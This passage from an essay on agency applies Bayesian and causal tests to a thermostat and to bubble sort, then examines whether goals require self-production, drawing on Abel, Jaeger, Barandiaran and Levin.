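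The theorem also applies to a doorstop. Because a doorstop has only one state, it has only one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model that need not be taken seriously, and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. But they don't offer a way to measure how far a system is from this trivial case, so the mere existence of an interpretation is poor evidence that the system is an agent.

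### Testing a thermostat

The Bayesian comparison and the causal test are simple enough to apply by hand. Suppose a room's temperature varies between 18 and 22 degrees, and the thermostat detects only whether it is below 20. The thermostat can respond to each of its two readings by turning the heating on or off, so there are four possible fixed rules. We give each rule a weight of 1/4. We also consider three possible goals, each with a weight of 1/3: keeping the room close to 20 degrees, making it as hot as possible, and making it as cold as possible.

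Once we have seen the thermostat respond to both readings, only one rule and one goal still fit. D is therefore 1/4 and G is 1/3, which makes the probability of an agent 4/7, or 57%. If we add 15 and 25 degrees as possible targets, it falls to 44%. If the thermostat can distinguish four temperatures, there are 16 possible rules and it rises again:

| | Three possible goals | Five possible goals |
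|---|---|---|
| Two readings, 4 rules | 57% | 44% |
| Four readings, 16 rules | 84% | 76% |

Watching the thermostat for longer won't show whether to describe it as an agent, because the remaining rule and the remaining goal predict the same actions. Orseau and colleagues themselves place the thermostat "on the knife edge". Kenton and colleagues expected this kind of problem in systems with few possible behaviours, because every description of such systems is already short.

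For the causal test, we replace the heater with a cooler and leave the wiring alone. A system that was trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, and knew about the cooler, would now switch it on when the room was warm. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so by this test it is not an agent. The result would also break the tie in the Bayesian comparison, because the mechanical rule fits the behaviour before and after the change and none of the five goals does.

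However, designers who knew about the cooler would have wired the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore say the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They were thinking partly of AI systems whose policies are fixed after training. Such a policy usually fails the test, but the training process passes because it would have produced a different policy if actions had affected the world differently.

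### Testing bubble sort

We can start with a single pair of neighbouring numbers. The pair is in either the right or the wrong order, and it either swaps or stays, so there are again four rules. If the possible goals are ascending order, descending order and leaving the list alone, the calculation is the same as for the thermostat and gives a 57% probability of an agent.

The result changes if the system is the whole list. In a shuffled list of 100 numbers, about 50 neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, and swapping any of them brings the list one step closer to ascending order. Someone who knows only the goal can therefore give each swap a probability of about 1/50. But textbook bubble sort always swaps the next wrong pair it comes to, so the mechanical rule predicts every swap with certainty. Even if we started by giving that rule a million times less weight than the goal, it would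 have more weight after four swaps.

Whether cell-view bubble sort is better described as a device or an agent can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. The next swap depends on which number's turn it is. If the system includes the part of the computer that assigns turns, a mechanical description can predict every swap and a description based on the goal can't, so the program is almost certainly a device. If that part belongs to the surroundings, only the number whose turn it is can move, and the two descriptions are close to tied because they make nearly the same predictions.

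The causal test gives a clearer answer. Suppose we alter the program so that an instruction to swap a pair leaves it in place, and an instruction to leave a pair in place swaps it. A system that was trying to produce ascending order, and could learn about the change, would reverse its instructions. The sorting algorithm keeps issuing instructions by its old rule, so the list ends up in descending order.

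Cell-view selection sort isn't an agent by this test either. It gets around an immovable number, but only by following the same rule it follows when nothing is frozen. The causal test is stricter than William James's, which requires only that a system find another way to its end. As with the thermostat, a bubble sort together with its programmers would pass, because the programmers would notice the problem and rewrite the code.

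The same question about boundaries arises for bacteria. If someone altered *E. coli* so that the signal to tumble made it swim straight, the cell would presumably swim away from food. Natural selection might correct this over many generations, so the lineage could pass a test that each cell fails.

### Is agency relative to a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can avoid choices like these. They start from a widely used definition with four conditions and argue that each one depends on a choice:

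- *A boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- *Being the source of its own actions.* Whether a causal model shows this depends on which variables someone includes in it. Kenton and colleagues say the same of their own test.
- *A goal.* Every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that. A reward that is always zero fits any behaviour at all, because no action does worse than another. We need some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to decide which goals are meaningful.
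- *Adaptivity.* A fixed rule responds differently to different inputs, but always gives the same response to the same input. Whether that counts as adapting depends on which changes we decide to count.

The last point also affects the causal test. We said that the mouse changes its policy when the ice gets worse and that the sorting rule never changes. But we could also describe the mouse as following one fixed learning rule that takes everything that has happened to the mouse as input.

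Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave a proof and an exact definition of a frame to future work. Their examples make a good case that anyone who calls a system an agent should state these choices. Their argument is less convincing when they call the choices "arbitrary", because speed also depends on a frame of reference and is not arbitrary. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and physicists can calculate one speed from the other.

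Some disagreements about agency are like this. "The thermostat is not an agent" and "the thermostat and its designers together are an agent" can both be true because they describe different systems. The table of probabilities is more troubling because adding two goals the thermostat clearly doesn't have lowered the probability from 57% to 44%, although the system and its behaviour stayed the same. No rule converts one number into the other, so an analyst has to defend the list of goals.

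Formal tests still make it harder to pick a goal after the fact, because the analyst has to write down the boundary, the possible goals and their weights. Others can then repeat the calculation with different choices to see whether the answer changes. For an ordinary thermostat considered on its own, the causal test comes close to giving the same answer for every reasonable choice, but the Bayesian comparison doesn't.

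In their paper on regulators, Virgo and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the observer's role. Researchers could study every possible boundary and goal at once, or find a numerical measure of which choices are better. They could also argue on biological grounds that some goals are more basic than others. An organism's desired range might then be all the states in which it still exists. Enactivists favour this kind of approach, and if it works, an organism's most basic goal would not depend on what an observer chose to look for.

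## Must a system have something at stake to have goals of its own?

Many philosophers and some biologists think a system has goals of its own only if it has to keep producing itself. Otherwise, they argue, it can succeed or fail only by an observer's standard. A bacterium that can't find food dies, whereas when an immovable number keeps cell-view bubble sort from finishing, the numbers just stay where they are.

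### From self-production to agency

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", meaning self-production, in 1972. Under their definition, which *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) quotes, an autopoietic system is a network of processes whose products keep regenerating that network and make the system a distinct thing with a boundary. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because the cars it makes don't regenerate the factory.

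As the systems biologist Johannes Jaeger explains in *The Cyborg Myth* (2026), a cell produces itself in a circle:

1. Enzymes join amino acids into chains.
2. The chains fold into working proteins, including new enzymes, but only if conditions such as acidity are right inside the cell.
3. Proteins in the membrane keep those conditions right by controlling which chemicals enter and leave.

A living thing takes in food and energy from outside, but it makes all of its own working parts. Jaeger and others call this organisational closure. A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts the wax it burns, but it makes neither the wax nor the wick.

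The philosopher Hans Jonas contrasted organisms with engines in a passage that *Enaction for QBists* (2024) quotes. An engine that runs out of fuel stops but remains the same engine, whereas an organism dies if its metabolism stops for long enough, because metabolism continually rebuilds the organism.

A system could produce itself without doing anything we would call acting. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), therefore set three conditions for an agent:

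- *Individuality.* The system's own activity, and not an observer, separates it from its surroundings.
- *Asymmetry.* The system actively changes its exchanges with its surroundings and doesn't merely undergo them.
- *Norms.* It regulates those exchanges by a standard it can meet or miss, and this helps to keep it going.

Suppose a very simple cell consists of one enzyme that makes more of itself from food. If M is the amount of enzyme and f is the food supply, then

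dM/dt = f·M²/(1 + M²) − 0.4M

With f = 1, this is the equation for the latch that passed Pavlov's test, with neither stimulus present. M then settles at 2 or falls to 0, depending on its starting value. If f stays under 0.8, M falls to 0 from any starting value. The cell therefore has a standard to meet, which is to get enough food. If a falling M made the cell move in search of more food, the cell would also be acting to meet that standard.

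In the latch, M = 0 only meant that the cell had no memory of the bell. Whether M = 0 is death or a blank memory depends on what remains when M is 0, and the equation doesn't include that. So we can't find out whether a gene network has anything at stake by studying its dynamics alone.

### When is an attractor a goal?

Both M = 0 and M = 2 are attractors. Barandiaran and Rama (2025) point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that if goals were simply attractors, no system could fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

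Barandiaran and Rama look for the standard in what the parts of a system need from one another. The heart's function is to pump blood at a certain rate, because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on this to keep themselves going. They think an animal's habits depend on one another in a similar way. A single habit can reinforce itself, but they compare an isolated habit to a parasite. Only a whole web of habits gives an animal a behavioural identity that it can maintain or lose.

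They define a goal as a temporary attractor within this web. It has to start the behaviour, guide it around obstacles, and affect what happens when the behaviour ends. Their example is a party guest who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The guest tries the fridge, the pantry and a shop before finding some in a café, then starts looking for the glass. If every option had failed, the guest would have had to give up and find another way to feel at home at the party.

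They also apply the account to an error that Jean Piaget observed in babies. A baby who has repeatedly found a toy in one place watches someone hide it in another, but still reaches toward the first place. The reach is a mistake because it doesn't get the baby the toy, regardless of what an observer wanted to happen.

The sorting list does badly by this standard because nothing happens after it stops, whether it is in order or stuck. A model gene network in a steady state likewise stays there. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) draws a general contrast with agents, in which goals take the place of equilibria.

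*E. coli* may not meet the standard either. It keeps swimming and tumbling after it reaches food, and Barandiaran and Rama developed their account for animals with nervous systems and muscles. But the bacterium seems to meet the 2009 conditions, so self-production may be enough for a simple kind of agency but not for goals like the party guest's.

### Does the stake do any work?

A bacterium can have something at stake without being guided by it. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutant *E. coli* unable to digest the sugar galactose still swam towards it. The cells were responding to galactose and not to how well they were doing, though one could also call this a mistake, which a system with norms should be able to make. *E. coli* also has a receptor called Aer that responds to changes in the cell's energy production, and through it the cell's condition does affect where it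 swims.

Froese, Karelin and Ikegami raise a more general problem in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*. They agree that glucose means something to a bacterium, but they ask what effect that meaning has. Suppose Sid climbs a hill because he wants to. If the organisation of his brain and body fully explains the climb, there is nothing left for his wanting to explain. They therefore propose that goal-directed behaviour must differ measurably from other behaviour, in a way that physiology doesn't already explain.

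They suggest that when meaning affects behaviour, the processes in the body become less predictable. They call this speculative, and it would be hard to confirm. Cells are noisy for many reasons, so an increase in unpredictability could always come from an unmeasured, ordinary cause. The requirement would also exclude any fully deterministic system, however lifelike.

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon defends the view that a goal consists in how a system's processes constrain one another. His simplest example is the autogen, a hypothetical particle whose molecules speed up one another's production and release a by-product that assembles into a shell around them. The shell keeps the molecules from drifting apart, which would stop the reactions, and the reactions supply new material for the shell. If the shell breaks where raw materials are available, the reactions restart and build a new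 one.

Froese and colleagues think the autogen, as Deacon currently describes it, doesn't meet their requirement. It also seems to fail the asymmetry condition, since it can repair itself but can't go looking for raw materials. Still, it has something to lose, and it is far simpler than a bacterium.

### Jaeger's case against treating organisms as problem-solvers

Jaeger draws on the self-production view to criticise Levin's programme in "Why TAME is lame" (2024). According to a reply by the philosopher Matthew Segall, *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024), Jaeger argues that Levin exaggerates the importance of electrical patterns in development and evolution, and that Levin's experiments presuppose a particular metaphysics. Segall disagrees about the metaphysics, because Levin describes talk of minds as a tool for making predictions. Testing the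 claim about electrical patterns requires experiments on animals, and the results would have no bearing on sorting algorithms.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, says that an algorithm exists in a "small world", where someone has already specified the starting state, the target and the possible moves. An organism lives in a "large world", where nobody has listed what might matter. The description of a small world matches the sorting list exactly, and it also fits Chis-Ciure and Levin's idea of a problem space.

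Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, illustrate this by comparing how a paramecium and a porpoise experience water. To a paramecium, water is like syrup that it has to drill through. A porpoise hardly notices the thickness of water but has to deal with how it flows, so which properties of water matter depends on the organism as well as the water.

They then argue that no algorithm could work out what is relevant:

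1. To search for the relevant features of a situation, an algorithm needs a list of candidates.
2. Drawing up that list means deciding which features might be relevant, which is the same problem again.
3. Organisms do manage to find what is relevant, so they must do it by some means other than an algorithm.

Their alternative starts from need. It holds that something can be relevant to a being only if things can go well or badly for that being, and if it is fragile enough to have a reason to care.

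The second step is a good objection to measures like search efficiency, which can't be calculated until someone has chosen the states and the goal. The conclusion is less convincing. *E. coli* has only five kinds of receptor for steering, and they largely determine which chemicals it can treat as relevant. Evolution selected them, much as a programmer selects the inputs to a program. Jaeger also says that bacteria have evolved ways to tell nutrients from toxins. So the argument shows that something has to supply the frame for a search, but not that an algorithm couldn't supply it, since mutation and selection can themselves run as a program.

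Jaeger has another argument that doesn't depend on relevance. In a cell, genes encode the proteins that read the genes, so neither could exist without the other, whereas a computer's software doesn't build its hardware. Jaeger distinguishes this closure from feedback, which only adjusts existing processes. By that standard, the circuit in which genes A and B shut each other off has feedback but no closure, because its equations don't describe how the machinery that turns genes into proteins is made.

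Jaeger concludes that nobody can list all the possible states of a cell in advance, because its proteins need the right internal conditions to fold and those conditions depend on folded proteins. Any simulation of a cell would therefore be incomplete. But circular dependence alone doesn't rule out a complete simulation, since A and B also depend on each other and we can still calculate where they will settle. A better reason is that living things can produce molecules that nobody included in the equations. This clearly happens in a lineage over a million years, but it is less clear that it matters for what one bacterium does over a few hours.

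Jaeger accepts that programs can emulate self-production to some extent, and that life could exist in very different chemistries. In his view, a system's organisation matters, and it need not contain carbon.

### Does a network inherit the cell's stake?

The self-production criterion gives clear answers for the simplest cases:

| System | Makes its own working parts | Acts to keep itself going | What failure does to it |
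|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting list | No | No | Nothing |
| Gene network in a computer model | No | No | Nothing |
| Candle flame | No | No; it draws in air, but can't look for more wax | It goes out |
| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes | It can die |

A real gene network would also fail if we took it out of its cell. Genes can't make proteins without ribosomes, enzymes and energy, which the rest of the cell provides.

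Inside the cell, the network's responses can be right or wrong. If *E. coli* has only lactose to eat and the genes for digesting it stay off, the cell starves. By Barandiaran and Rama's reasoning, the network that controls those genes has a function, as the heart does. But a heart doesn't have goals of its own merely because a body depends on it. Likewise, the network has a function because the cell has something at stake, while the goal belongs to the cell.

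In the conditioning experiments, an association stored in a network would have a function only if the cell relied on it. Nobody has shown that a neuroblastoma cell needs TPX2 to affect PP2A after the two stimuli have occurred together. The *E. coli* that researchers engineered to store an association would probably grow better without the circuit, because making its proteins uses energy. Researchers could look for a function by erasing a natural association and checking whether the cells then did worse in the conditions that had produced it.

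The question is harder to answer for cells inside a body, because a cell and the body can have different things at stake. A network that helps a neuroblastoma cell divide benefits the cell but may kill a child with the cancer. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) notes that Maturana and Varela developed autopoiesis for single cells, and that its extension to multicellular organisms is less clear. Levin's framework is more useful here because it allows cells and bodies to have goals of different sizes that can conflict.

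### Levin's replies and the borderline cases

In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* (2025), Levin argues against drawing a line between organisms and machines. He also claims to belong to the same tradition as Maturana and Varela, which makes some sense because they called cells autopoietic machines.

Levin complains that people who deny that organisms are machines rarely define "machine". They might mean a twentieth-century engine, or anything that engineers could ever build. Jaeger does define it, as a physical system whose functions a universal computer could simulate perfectly. Levin would answer that our models don't fully capture even simple machines, so having an incomplete model of something can't be what distinguishes life from everything else. The clustering in the sorting lists is a weak example of this, because anyone can simulate it, but the general point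 is still a reason not to rely too heavily on what we can't model.

Levin also returns to hybrids of living cells and machinery. The self-production view can handle some of them, since its criterion is how the whole maintains itself, not what it is made of. But a person who needs a pacemaker to stay alive depends on a part the body can't make or repair. Closure is then no longer complete, yet the person clearly still has goals. Defenders of the criterion therefore have to say how much of itself a system must produce, and any threshold will look arbitrary.

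Dormancy also makes it harder to distinguish organisms from algorithms and machines. Jaeger contrasts organisms with algorithms, which we can store and reload without affecting their performance. Yet laboratories keep *E. coli* in freezers for years and then revive it. A frozen bacterium is much like Jonas's engine at a standstill, and both can still be damaged beyond repair.

Levin also argues that an embryo develops gradually, with no moment at which chemistry becomes a purposeful mind. This is a problem for anyone who thinks goals require a brain, but less so for Jaeger, because a fertilised egg is already a living cell that makes its own parts. The gradual change that matters for the self-production view happened at the origin of life. Jaeger acknowledges that all the processes in a modern cell need one another and are very unlikely to have started together by chance, so there must have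 been intermediate steps. Some early systems would then have been only partly self-producing, which suggests that having a stake is a matter of degree. That is closer to Levin's position than to a sharp divide between life and machines.

### Does the criterion settle the question by definition?

Levin imagines an eloquent, likeable visitor from space who looks metallic and may have been designed by other minds. Jaeger's view allows metallic life if it produces itself. But suppose the visitor came from a factory and can't make its own parts. It tells us its plans, changes them when we object and complains when we get in its way. Denying that it has goals of its own just because of where its parts come from seems to settle the matter by definition.

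Defenders of the stakes criterion can reply that the cybernetic criterion also rests on a definition, and that only theirs explains why failure is bad for the system. This is fair, but the reply would be stronger if having a stake predicted some behaviour that a system without one couldn't show. Hungry organisms often behave differently from well-fed ones, but a robot with a battery gauge can also change its behaviour when its charge is low.

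Systems can also pursue goals that endanger their own survival. People go on hunger strike, and salmon swim upriver to spawn and die. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice in nature by its benefits for offspring and relatives. Barandiaran and Rama can also appeal to an identity that consists of habits as well as metabolism. They mention a musician who keeps training for a concert in a hall that no longer exists. These answers may be right, but they imply that we can at most use self-production to identify which systems can have goals of their own, not to determine which goals those systems have.

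The criterion is most useful for deciding whose goal something is. It gives another reason to doubt that clustering is a list's own goal, because the list is no better or worse off when its numbers cluster. This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, who claim only that their lists have a cybernetic goal.
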